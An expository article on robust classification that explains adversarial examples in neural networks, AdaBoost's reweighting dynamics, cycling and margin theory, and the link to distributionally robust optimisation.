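# Hard-example reweighting and adversarial training as routes to robust classifiers

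## Classifiers, margins and worst-case inputs

Hard-example reweighting and adversarial training are two ways to train a classifier, a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Both concentrate on hard examples, meaning inputs that the current classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, whereas ordinary training aims for few mistakes on average. Reweighting uses hard examples from the existing training data, while adversarial training creates them by altering that data. Reweighting grew out of boosting, a family of algorithms from the 1990s that combine many crude classifiers into an accurate one. Adversarial training followed the discovery in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network misclassify an image. Such mistakes matter most where someone has a reason to cause them, as in face recognition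 or malware detection.

### Training on the average

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a classifier typically computes a real-valued score f(x) and outputs its sign. The points with score zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, it computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score, so the boundary consists of the points where two classes tie for first place. The simplest case is the linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input coordinate and b is a constant. In two dimensions, its boundary is a straight line.

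The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is hard to optimise directly because a small change in the weights usually changes no decisions and so leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a function that falls continuously as y·f(x) rises, where y is the true label. Two common surrogates are the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), and the exponential loss, exp(−y·f(x)). Both are about 0.13 when y·f(x) = 2. At −5, a confident mistake, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss about 148, so the choice of surrogate determines how much a badly misclassified example counts.

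*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes boosting and the support vector machine, a classic method of fitting linear boundaries, as procedures that minimise a convex surrogate for the 0-1 loss. Convexity makes the computation efficient. The paper also bounds a classifier's excess 0-1 error in terms of its excess surrogate loss.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Each of the n examples has weight 1/n, however easy or hard it is to classify.

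A training set is separable if some classifier of the kind in use gets every example right. For a linear classifier, this requires weights w and a bias b with y(w·x + b) > 0 on every example. If one such boundary exists, infinitely many do, and the training loss can be a poor way to tell them apart. Take two training points, (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. With b = 0, the weights w = (3, −1) and w = (1, 1) both give these points scores of 2 and −2. Any surrogate loss that depends only on the score is therefore the same for both classifiers, but the second boundary is much further from the data. Multiplying either set of weights by ten cuts the logistic loss from 0.13 to about two billionths without moving the boundary.

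### The distance from an input to the boundary

The input margin is the smallest change to an input, measured in a stated norm, that changes the classifier's decision. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel value in an image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as its l2 input margin there.

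For a linear classifier the margin has an exact formula. A change δ carries x to the boundary when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, that is, when w·δ = −(w·x + b). Suppose that no coordinate may move by more than ε. Coordinate i can then shift the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, and all the coordinates together can shift it by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The boundary comes within reach once ε‖w‖₁ equals the size of the score, so the l-infinity distance is

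|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the dual norm of w. This follows from Hölder's inequality. The dual of l-infinity is l1, so the l-infinity distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. Moving every coordinate by this amount, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero, reaches the boundary. The l2 norm is its own dual, so the l2 distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and the shortest path is perpendicular to the boundary.

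In the earlier example, w = (3, −1), b = 0 and the point x = (1, 1) has a score of 3 − 1 = 2. The l1 norm of w is 4, so the l-infinity distance to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. The change (−0.5, +0.5) moves the point to (0.5, 1.5), where the score is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The l2 norm of w is √10, so the l2 distance is 2/√10, about 0.63, and the change that attains it is (−0.6, +0.2). Each change is the smallest in its own norm but not in the other. A point on the boundary is a tie and the decision flips just beyond it, so *DeepFool* overshoots by 2 per cent.

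With w = (1, 1), the same point also scores 2, but its l-infinity distance from the decision boundary is 2/2 = 1, twice the distance with w = (3, −1). Doubling w = (3, −1) to (6, −2) raises the score to 4 but leaves the distance at 0.5. The score must therefore be divided by the size of the weights before it can show whether the input margin is large.

The l1 norm also grows with the number of coordinates, which matters for images because they have many pixels. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier puts a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 on every pixel and gives an image a score of 2. The l1 norm of the weights is 78.4, so moving each pixel by 0.026 against the sign of its weight is enough to reach the boundary. That is between six and seven steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If each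 pixel moved by the same amount in a random direction, the score would typically change by only about 0.07, because the effects of the individual pixels would mostly cancel out instead of adding up.

### Adversarial examples in neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that neural networks have very small input margins too. They looked for the smallest l2 change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser that traded the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied, including AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time. They named the altered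 images adversarial examples.

The MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues show that a network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on slightly altered ones. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training data, constructed adversarial examples against one, and enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of that size, so a quirk of one training sample is unlikely to explain the errors. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low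 probability, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation based on the arithmetic in the previous section. Modern networks are built largely from linear or piecewise linear parts because these are easy to optimise, but many small, aligned changes to the input can shift a nearly linear function of many coordinates a long way. Their clearest example is a linear model, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. For a neural network, they used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as they had used the weights in the linear case, and moved each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This attack, the fast gradient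 sign method, made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images at ε = 0.25. They also found that errors persisted over wide, continuous ranges of ε along the attack direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.

The results of Szegedy and colleagues fit this account in one respect. Their lightly regularised linear classifier misclassified images after changes of about 0.062 per pixel, hardly more than the 0.058 for their network with two hidden layers, so depth cannot be the main cause. Another linear classifier, regularised very heavily, required changes of 0.14 but had a test error of 20%.

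The linear account is not literally true of deep networks, though. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) show that an image and its adversarial counterpart do not lie on the same linear piece of the network, and that the function bends significantly more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image is still a good enough guide to a damaging direction, even though the function is not linear along that direction.

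Networks have no formula for the input margin like the one for a linear classifier, so it has to be estimated. *DeepFool* approximates the margin by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current point, stepping to the boundary of that approximation and repeating until the decision changes. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the average change it needed was about 0.2% of the image's length as a vector of pixel values. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, about twenty-five times as much. *DeepFool* isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change either, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) builds on the method to find smaller ones. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, so a weak attack makes a fragile classifier look more robust than it is.

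### Accuracy in the worst case

The worst case depends on the perturbation set, which is the set of changes an adversary may make to an input, such as changing each pixel's value by at most 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose this set to capture which images look alike to a person, and they concede that the l-infinity version does so only roughly. A rotation by a few degrees hardly troubles a human viewer but can lie far outside the l-infinity set.

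One must also specify what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients from them. In a transfer attack, the adversary lacks this access and constructs adversarial examples on a substitute network, hoping they will also fool the target classifier. The white-box attack is the stricter test because the adversary can fit it to the finished classifier.

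Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. With θ for the classifier's parameters, S for the perturbation set and L for the loss, the aim is to choose θ so as to minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Without the inner maximum, this objective is the ordinary average loss, which ERM replaces with the average over the training set. The maximum is taken over changes to each input, but the loss is still averaged over inputs, so a classifier can do well by this measure and still fail on a small group of unusual inputs. Minimising the largest loss on any training example is a different aim, and it would not account for altered inputs.

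Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation set. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* shows how far apart the two can be. It trains a small network on MNIST in the ordinary way and attacks it after each pass through the data with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and projects it back into the perturbation set, which here allows each pixel to shift by at most 0.1. Between the first pass and the tenth, clean accuracy rose from 96.9% to 98.9%, while robust accuracy fell from 33% to 29%.

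Against a perfect attack that can shift each coordinate by up to ε, robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right with an l-infinity margin greater than ε. For a linear classifier, the worst-case shift lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁. For example, the point (1, 1) with label +1 has a score of 2 under w = (3, −1). At ε = 0.4 the worst-case score is 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, so the point is still classified correctly, but at ε = 0.6 the score falls to −0.4. Real attacks on networks are imperfect, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a stronger attack can lower it later.

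ERM only needs a boundary that separates the training points. To be robust on those points, a classifier must also keep the whole box of permitted changes around each one on the correct side. Mądry and colleagues argue that this can require a significantly more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network. Statisticians have studied in depth when minimising an ordinary surrogate loss also minimises the 0-1 error, but *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) notes that fewer results exist when the loss is the worst value within a ball around each input.

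Reweighting gives more weight to the training examples that the current classifier gets wrong, without changing the examples themselves. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost is the classic example. Adversarial training searches the perturbation set around each training example for a change that raises the loss, then trains the classifier on the altered input. Does either method produce a decision boundary far from the inputs that matter, including those outside the training set?

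## How AdaBoost reweights misclassified examples and what it converges to

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, was the first practical boosting algorithm. It relies on a weak learner, a procedure that returns classifiers only somewhat better than chance on any weighting of the training set. A typical weak classifier compares one input feature with a threshold, for instance labelling an email as spam if it has more than three exclamation marks. AdaBoost calls the weak learner many times, changing the weights on the training examples between calls, and combines the resulting classifiers in a weighted vote.

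### The algorithm

With n training examples and labels of +1 and −1, AdaBoost runs as follows.

1. Give every example a weight of 1/n.
2. Pass the weighted examples to the weak learner, which returns a classifier h with outputs of +1 or −1.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that h gets wrong. This is the weighted error ε. The edge of h is r = 1 − 2ε, the weight it gets right minus the weight it gets wrong.
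4. Give h a vote weight of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. Multiply the weight of each example that h got wrong by exp(α) and the weight of each example it got right by exp(−α). Divide all the weights by their sum, Z, so that they again add up to 1.
6. Go back to step 2. After the last round, T, classify an input x by the sign of F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

Suppose there are ten examples, each with an initial weight of 0.1, and the first weak classifier misclassifies three of them. Its weighted error is 0.3, its edge is 0.4 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.42. Step 5 multiplies the weights of the three misclassified examples by 1.53 and those of the other seven by 0.65, so the weights now sum to 0.917. Dividing by this sum gives each misclassified example a weight of 0.167 and each correctly classified one a weight of 0.071.

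*The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) reduces step 5 to one division. Each example's old weight is divided by 1 + r if h was right and by 1 − r if h was wrong. In the example, the weights become 0.1/1.4 = 0.071 where h was right and 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 where it was wrong. The three wrong examples now have a total weight of 0.5, so the classifier just added is no better than chance on the new weights. The same happens after every round, which forces the weak learner to produce a different classifier in the next one.

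Suppose the weak learner has only three classifiers and always returns the one with the lowest weighted error. One classifier is wrong on examples 1 to 3, another on 4 to 6, and the third on 7 to 10. The last three columns of the table give the total weight of each group after each round.

| Round | Classifier wrong on | Weighted error | Edge | Vote weight | Examples 1–3 | Examples 4–6 | Examples 7–10 |
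|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.42 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 4–6 | 0.214 | 0.571 | 0.65 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 7–10 | 0.182 | 0.636 | 0.75 | 0.194 | 0.306 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1–3 | 0.194 | 0.611 | 0.71 | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.310 |
| 5 | 4–6 | 0.190 | 0.621 | 0.73 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.191 |

Each classifier alone misclassifies three or four of the ten examples, but after round 3 their weighted vote gets every example right. The vote is closest on examples 7 to 10, where correct votes of 0.42 and 0.65 outweigh a wrong vote of 0.75.

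The voting margin of an example is the weight of its correct votes minus the weight of its wrong votes, divided by the total vote weight. In symbols, it is y·F(x)/(α₁ + … + α_T), which lies between −1 and 1. For examples 7 to 10 after round 3, it is about 0.18.

### Why the training error falls

After T rounds, the weight of example i is exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) / (n·Z₁·Z₂⋯Z_T), because each round contributes one exponential factor and one division. The weights add up to 1, so the average of exp(−yF(x)) over the training set must equal the product Z₁·Z₂⋯Z_T. This average is the exponential loss from the previous section. It counts every mistake as at least 1, so it can't be smaller than the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong. Snedeker (2022), in *Optimal AdaBoost Converges*, quotes the classic formula Z = √(1 − r²), which gives

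training error ≤ √(1 − r₁²) · √(1 − r₂²) ⋯ √(1 − r_T²).

In round 1 of the example, √(1 − 0.16) = 0.917, as before. After round 3 the bound is 0.58 and the true training error is already zero, so the bound can be very loose early on. But it shrinks exponentially as long as the edges stay above some fixed positive value. With 1,000 examples, the training error must be zero once the bound is below 1/1,000. The bound falls below that within 80 rounds if every weak classifier has a weighted error of at most 30%, and within 1,375 rounds if the limit is 45%.

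The same identity shows that an example's weight is its share of the total exponential loss. AdaBoost performs coordinate descent on that loss. In each round it picks one weak classifier and increases only that classifier's vote weight, by the amount that lowers the loss most. AdaBoost therefore minimises an unweighted average loss, as ERM does, and uses the reweighting to find the next classifier to add. The exponential makes the weights very uneven, so a single wrong label can gain a great deal of influence.

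### The game between examples and classifiers

Rudin and colleagues put all the information AdaBoost uses into a table M, with a row for each training example and a column for each weak classifier. An entry is +1 where the classifier is right and −1 where it is wrong. The table defines a zero-sum game. One player chooses weights for the examples to make the best weak classifier's weighted accuracy as low as possible. The opponent chooses vote weights for the classifiers to make the weighted vote as favorable as possible on the example where it does worst.

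If the weights on the examples are d, the best classifier's edge is the largest entry of dᵀM. If the vote weights are λ, scaled to add up to 1, the smallest voting margin is the smallest entry of Mλ. Von Neumann's min-max theorem says that the two players meet at the same value:

min over d of (largest edge) = max over λ of (smallest voting margin) = ρ.

In the ten-example problem, ρ is 1/3. If each group has a total weight of 1/3, every classifier has an edge of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so no vote can give every example a margin above 1/3. If the three classifiers have equal votes, two are right and one is wrong on each example, so every margin is exactly 1/3.

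By the theorem, a weak learner can find an edge of at least ρ on every weighting of the training examples if and only if some weighted vote gives every example a voting margin of at least ρ. When ρ is positive, many weighted votes classify the whole training set correctly. Determining which one AdaBoost finds means asking separately whether the example weights converge, whether the combined classifier converges, and whether its smallest voting margin reaches ρ, since the answers can differ.

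### The weights keep moving

Collins, Schapire and Singer proved in 2002 that the weights converge to a fixed set of values if ρ = 0. They cannot do so if ρ is positive, because each round divides every weight by 1 + r or 1 − r, and r is never below ρ, so every nonzero weight must change.

The weights can cycle. In the ten-example problem, the group weights approach 0.500, 0.309 and 0.191, and these values rotate among the three groups forever. By round 5, the weights in the table match these values to three decimal places. Rudin and colleagues proved that AdaBoost always ends up in such a cycle when there are three classifiers and each is wrong on one of three examples. A group of examples that the same classifiers get wrong behaves like a single example, so the result also covers the ten-example problem. The edge in the cycle is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is the golden ratio minus one.

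The weights converge to the cycle quickly because each round multiplies their deviation from it by about −0.38. The smallest group weight is about 0.0035 above its limit after round 3, 0.0013 below it after round 4 and 0.0005 above it after round 5. AdaBoost ends up choosing the three classifiers equally often and with equal edges, so each gets a third of the total vote and every example has a voting margin of 1/3. Here the weights keep cycling while the combined classifier converges to the best one possible. The smallest voting margin approaches 1/3 unevenly. It is 0.18 after round 3, then 0.11, 0.16 and 0.26 after the next three rounds.

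Rudin and colleagues found cycles in almost all the small random tables they examined. With m examples and m classifiers, where each classifier is wrong on a different example, they found at least (m − 1)! stable cycles. They also proved that in any stable cycle, AdaBoost concentrates on a fixed set of examples that all have the same voting margin, the smallest in the training set. The weights of all other examples shrink to zero.

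One of their random tables behaved differently. Small changes in the starting point led to quite different runs, some of which moved in and out of cycles. In one run AdaBoost followed a cycle of 14 rounds until round 9,381, left it, and settled into it again only after more than 13,000 rounds. It left the cycle because the weights had drifted very slowly until a different weak classifier became the best at one step, which changed the course of the run. AdaBoost's update isn't continuous where the best classifier switches, so a tiny difference in the weights can have a large effect.

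### A case in which the weights never cycle

In *Open Problem* (2012), Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether AdaBoost's weights always converge to a cycle. Later work on the cycles did not settle the question. *Limit Cycles of AdaBoost* (2022), for instance, models them by analogy with the dynamics of continued fractions.

Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, shows that AdaBoost's example weights do not always converge to a finite cycle. The counterexample in the revised version has 2,500 training examples and eight weak classifiers, and AdaBoost starts from equal weights. The value of the game, which Wang calls the weak-learning margin, is 1/5, so some weak classifier always has a weighted error of at most 40%. The weights still do not approach any finite cycle, however AdaBoost breaks ties between equally good classifiers.

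The construction joins two small learning problems. Component A has four examples and four weak classifiers. Component B has the same examples and classifiers, plus a fifth, easier example. Each example in the joint problem pairs one example from A with one from B, giving 20 pairs. Four of the eight classifiers use only the A half of a pair, and the other four use only the B half. If each pair's initial weight is the product of a weight for its A half and a weight for its B half, the weights keep this product form. Each round then updates only the component with the better available classifier.

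On its own, each component would approach the same cycle. Half the cycle takes five rounds, which Wang calls a burst. A burst multiplies A's distance from the cycle by about 0.3074 and B's by about 0.4515. B approaches more slowly because of the additional example.

Near the cycle, the component that is further away has the larger edge, so AdaBoost applies the next burst to it. This brings that component closer, and eventually the other one is further away and receives the next burst. If both start at the same distance, the first burst goes to A, and the two factors are exact, then the order of the bursts is A, B, B, A, B, A, B, B, A, and so on.

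Neither component can get far ahead of the other, so the two distances always stay within a constant factor of each other. After N_A bursts for A and N_B for B, this means that N_A·ln 0.3074 and N_B·ln 0.4515 differ by no more than a fixed amount. A's share of the bursts must therefore approach

ln 0.4515 / (ln 0.3074 + ln 0.4515) ≈ 0.4026.

The proof relies on the exact value of this share being irrational. If it were rational, some positive whole-number power of A's factor would equal some positive whole-number power of B's. Both factors are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, so each has a quantity that number theory calls a norm, which is 1/2 for A's factor and 1 for B's. Equal powers would have equal norms, once both are taken in a common number system, but a positive power of 1/2 cannot equal 1.

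Suppose the weights converged to a finite cycle. Each burst moves a component to the opposite side of its own cycle, so we can tell from the weights which component just had its turn. The sequence of turns would therefore eventually repeat, making A's share of the turns a ratio of whole numbers, which contradicts the fact that this share is irrational.

To obtain equal starting weights, Wang found a suitable start where every pair's weight is a multiple of 1/2,500, then replaced each pair with the corresponding number of identical copies. AdaBoost needs 140 rounds from this start to get close enough to the cycle for the argument to apply. The original construction needed 10³⁰ examples for the same purpose.

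The language model GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key technical arguments, and Wang spent over a month checking them. A program verifies all the finite calculations in exact arithmetic, and a second implementation in other software reproduces the main inequalities. Both implementations follow the same mathematical specification, so a mistake in it would go undetected.

Wang's result means that an analysis of AdaBoost can't in general assume that the algorithm ends in a cycle and then study that cycle. It doesn't show that AdaBoost often fails to end in one. The proof covers product-form starting weights close to those Wang chose, and Wang grants that such an artificial construction has limited direct consequences in practice.

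### Whether the classifier settles

The combined classifier depends on each weak classifier's share of the total vote, which is an average over all the rounds so far. Such an average can converge even if the sequence of rounds never repeats. In Wang's example, the order of the bursts stays irregular forever, but A's share of the bursts approaches 0.4026 and the edges within a burst approach fixed values, so the vote shares should converge too.

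Belanich and Ortiz proved a general result of this kind using ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages in systems that evolve step by step. According to Wang's summary, time averages, the combined classifier and the voting margins all converge under certain conditions. One condition is that ties for the best weak classifier stop occurring after some round. At a tie, a small change in the weights can switch AdaBoost from one classifier to another, so this condition keeps the process away from the jumps that make it hard to analyse. Wang's counterexample concerns the weights themselves and is consistent with this theorem.

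Snedeker's proof that the voting margins converge without any such condition has a gap. Its central lemma shows that, for any fixed l, the margins in rounds t and t + l get arbitrarily close as t grows. Snedeker concludes that the margins must approach a limit because they are bounded, but this doesn't follow. The function sin(ln t) is also bounded and changes less and less over any fixed number of rounds, yet it keeps swinging between −1 and 1.

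### How large the smallest voting margin becomes

In AdaBoost's early years, researchers were puzzled that its test error often did not rise even after a very large number of rounds, although the combined classifier kept growing. In 1998, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee proposed an explanation based on the size of the voting margins. They proved a bound on the test error that improves as the margins on the training set increase, and they showed that AdaBoost tends to increase them. This raised the question of whether AdaBoost finds the largest possible minimum margin, ρ.

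Minimising the exponential loss is not enough to guarantee large voting margins. If a weighted vote gets every training example right, however narrowly, multiplying all its weights by a growing constant drives the loss to zero without changing the margins. Scaling up a linear classifier in the previous section likewise lowered its loss without moving the boundary. Any large margins must therefore come from the particular way AdaBoost minimises the loss.

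Rudin and colleagues proved that AdaBoost can fail to reach the maximum margin. Their example has eight training examples and eight weak classifiers. Vote weights in the proportions 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 give every example a voting margin of 6/16, or 3/8. AdaBoost, started from equal weights, can fall into a cycle that uses only the first three classifiers, and its smallest margin then approaches 1/3. Each of these three classifiers misclassifies a different group of examples, and all three classify the one remaining example correctly. This is the same cycle as in the ten-example problem, and 1/3 is the best smallest margin the three can achieve on their own. A better vote needs the other five classifiers, but AdaBoost never uses them in this cycle because it always picks the classifier with the largest edge. At every step, one of the three has an edge of 0.618, while none of the other five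 exceeds 0.603.

AdaBoost can end up with a smaller margin when the weak learner doesn't always return the best classifier. In a second case, with four training examples and five classifiers, AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin of 1/2 if it always gets the best weak classifier, but the margin can end up at 1/3 if the weak learner may return any classifier whose edge is above 1/2.

There is still a floor, and it follows from the formula for the weights. No weight can exceed 1, so exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) is at most n·Z₁⋯Z_T. Taking logarithms and inserting Z = √(1 − r²) gives, for every training example,

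yᵢF(xᵢ) ≥ −½ Σ ln(1 − r_t²) − ln n,

where the sum runs over all rounds. The voting margin is this score divided by the total vote weight, which is ½ Σ ln((1 + r_t)/(1 − r_t)). As the number of rounds grows, ln n becomes negligible. What remains is a ratio of two sums, and it can't be smaller than the smallest ratio of their matching terms. Every edge is at least ρ, and the ratio of the terms rises with the edge, so in the limit the smallest voting margin is at least

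Υ(ρ) = −ln(1 − ρ²) / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

Rätsch and Warmuth established this bound, which improves on an earlier guarantee of ρ/2. The improvement is slight for small ρ: at ρ = 0.1, Υ is 0.0501 compared with 0.05, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 0.262 compared with 0.25. In the eight-by-eight example, the lower bound on the margin is 0.192, AdaBoost reaches 0.333, and the maximum is 0.375.

Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2007), in *Analysis of Boosting Algorithms Using the Smooth Margin Function*, proved that the bound cannot be improved, because in some cases AdaBoost's margin comes arbitrarily close to Υ(ρ). They also showed that if all the edges lie between two values, the limiting margin lies between the values of Υ at those two points. An edge of 0.618 gives Υ = 1/3, which is the margin in both of the golden-ratio cycles above. AdaBoost therefore comes close to the bound only if the weak learner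 keeps returning classifiers with edges barely above ρ.

### Algorithms that maximise the margin, and Breiman's objection

Several variants of AdaBoost do reach the maximum margin. Leo Breiman's arc-gv provably converges to it, unlike AdaBoost, although the pseudocode of the two algorithms differs in just one line, according to Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006). AdaBoost\*, by Rätsch and Warmuth, gets within a chosen distance ν of the maximum in 2·log₂(n)/ν² rounds, which is about 200,000 rounds for 1,000 examples and ν = 0.01. The user has to choose ν carefully, because a smaller value makes the result more precise but the algorithm slower.

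Rudin and colleagues' coordinate ascent boosting needs no such setting. It increases a differentiable approximation of the smallest voting margin in every round and has been proven to converge quickly to the maximum. AdaBoost has no comparable guarantee of progress, because its smallest margin can fall from one round to the next. Grove and Schuurmans' LP-AdaBoost treats the whole task as a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

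If large margins explain low test error, these algorithms should beat AdaBoost. But Breiman found that arc-gv achieved larger minimum margins than AdaBoost and did worse on test data, which seemed to seriously undermine the margin explanation. Grove and Schuurmans saw a similar pattern with LP-AdaBoost in tightly controlled experiments.

Reyzin and Schapire later revisited Breiman's experiments and, as Rudin and colleagues report, found that arc-gv's weak classifiers were more complex than AdaBoost's. A vote among more complex classifiers can fit more chance patterns in the training set, so two votes with equal margins can have different test errors. When Reyzin and Schapire controlled for complexity, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had much larger margins over the training set as a whole and generally a lower test error.

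This is a good answer to Breiman, and it also limits what one can expect from maximising the minimum margin. The minimum may depend on a few difficult examples, and an algorithm that raises it without regard to the other examples can lower many of their margins. The 1998 theory concerns the distribution of margins across the training set, and the version that uses only the minimum is a slightly weaker restatement.

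Comparisons between algorithms can't easily isolate the effect of the margin, since the algorithms differ in other ways. Rudin and colleagues therefore used AdaBoost alone, on a single data set, and controlled the edges so that different runs reached different margins. Test error fell dramatically as the margin increased. This supports the margin explanation in at least one case, but only for ordinary test inputs, not altered ones.

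### Why a voting margin is not an input margin

The voting margin measures how one-sided the vote on an example is. Nothing in AdaBoost connects it to the input margin, which is the example's distance to the decision boundary. Rudin and colleagues remark that the space of inputs never appears explicitly in their calculations, because the table M contains everything the algorithm uses. Two training sets with the same table produce the same weights, votes and voting margins, even if the inputs in one are a thousand times closer together.

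Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and there are a hundred weak classifiers. Each votes +1 if the input is above its cut-off and −1 otherwise, and all the cut-offs lie between 0.49 and 0.50. An example at 0.501 with label +1 gets every vote, so its voting margin is 1, the largest possible. A shift of 0.012, about three steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, takes it to 0.489. This is below all the cut-offs, so every vote reverses and the voting margin becomes −1. The decision flips before all the votes do. If the votes have equal weight and the cut-offs are evenly spaced, it flips near 0.495, so the input margin is only about 0.006.

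An example can also have a small voting margin but a large input margin. Suppose that 51 classifiers have a cut-off of 0.1 and 49 have a cut-off of 0.95, all with equal votes. An example at 0.9 with label +1 gets 51 correct votes and 49 wrong ones, so its voting margin is only 0.02. But the decision stays the same until the input falls to 0.1, so the input margin is 0.8.

More rounds of boosting don't correct this. If no training example lies between two cut-offs, their classifiers have the same column in M, so AdaBoost can't distinguish them. A cut-off in the middle of a wide gap between the classes leaves room on both sides, while one right next to a training example leaves almost none on that side.

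The voting margin is a distance in the space of votes rather than the space of inputs. If we represent an input x by the list of its votes, h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, the combined classifier is a linear classifier of that list, with the vote weights as its weights. By the formula from the previous section, the l-infinity distance from the list to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the l1 norm of the weights, which is the size of the voting margin. A voting margin of 1/3 therefore means that every vote could move by up to 1/3 without changing the decision. But each vote is either +1 or −1, so a vote that changes must change by 2, and a tiny change to the input can change many votes at once.

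A voting margin can be turned into a guarantee about inputs if we know how quickly the votes change with the input. Suppose each weak classifier gives a graded output between −1 and 1 that changes by at most L times the change in the input. The normalised vote then changes no faster than that, so the input margin is at least the size of the voting margin divided by L. With L = 10, a voting margin of 0.3 guarantees an input margin of at least 0.03. A classifier with a cut-off has no finite L, because its vote jumps at the cut-off. Another way to get a guarantee is to count a vote as correct only if it stays correct throughout the perturbation set, so that the entries in the table depend on the inputs in that set.

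## Hard examples chosen by reweighting data and by perturbing inputs

One can describe both AdaBoost and adversarial training as games against an opponent who makes the classifier's task as hard as the rules allow. In AdaBoost the opponent picks weights for the training examples, and in adversarial training it picks changes to the inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) covers both games with a single objective. It chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise

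max over Q in 𝒬 of [ average over (x, y) drawn from Q of L(θ, x, y) ],

where L is the loss and 𝒬 is a set of distributions around the training distribution P. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, present DRO as a blend of two older approaches. If 𝒬 contains only P, the objective is the ordinary average loss, as in ERM. If 𝒬 contains every distribution on some region of inputs, the opponent puts all its probability on the single worst input there, however unlikely that input is. Between these extremes, the choice of 𝒬 decides which hard examples the opponent can reach.

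### Changing the weights of existing examples

Suppose there are n training examples with losses L₁ to Lₙ. The opponent gives example i a weight rᵢ, its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The weights must be nonnegative and average 1, and the opponent chooses them to maximize the average of rᵢLᵢ. An f-divergence ball limits how uneven the weights can be by requiring the average of f(rᵢ) to be at most δ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson χ² divergence, and f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

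If eight of ten examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have a loss of 2.0, the average loss is (0.8 + 4.0)/10 = 0.48. If no weight may exceed 5, the opponent gives each of the two hard examples a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0, so the weighted average is 2.0. This is the mean loss on the worst fifth of the data, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 20% level. In general, capping the weights at 1/α gives the mean loss on the worst fraction α of the data.

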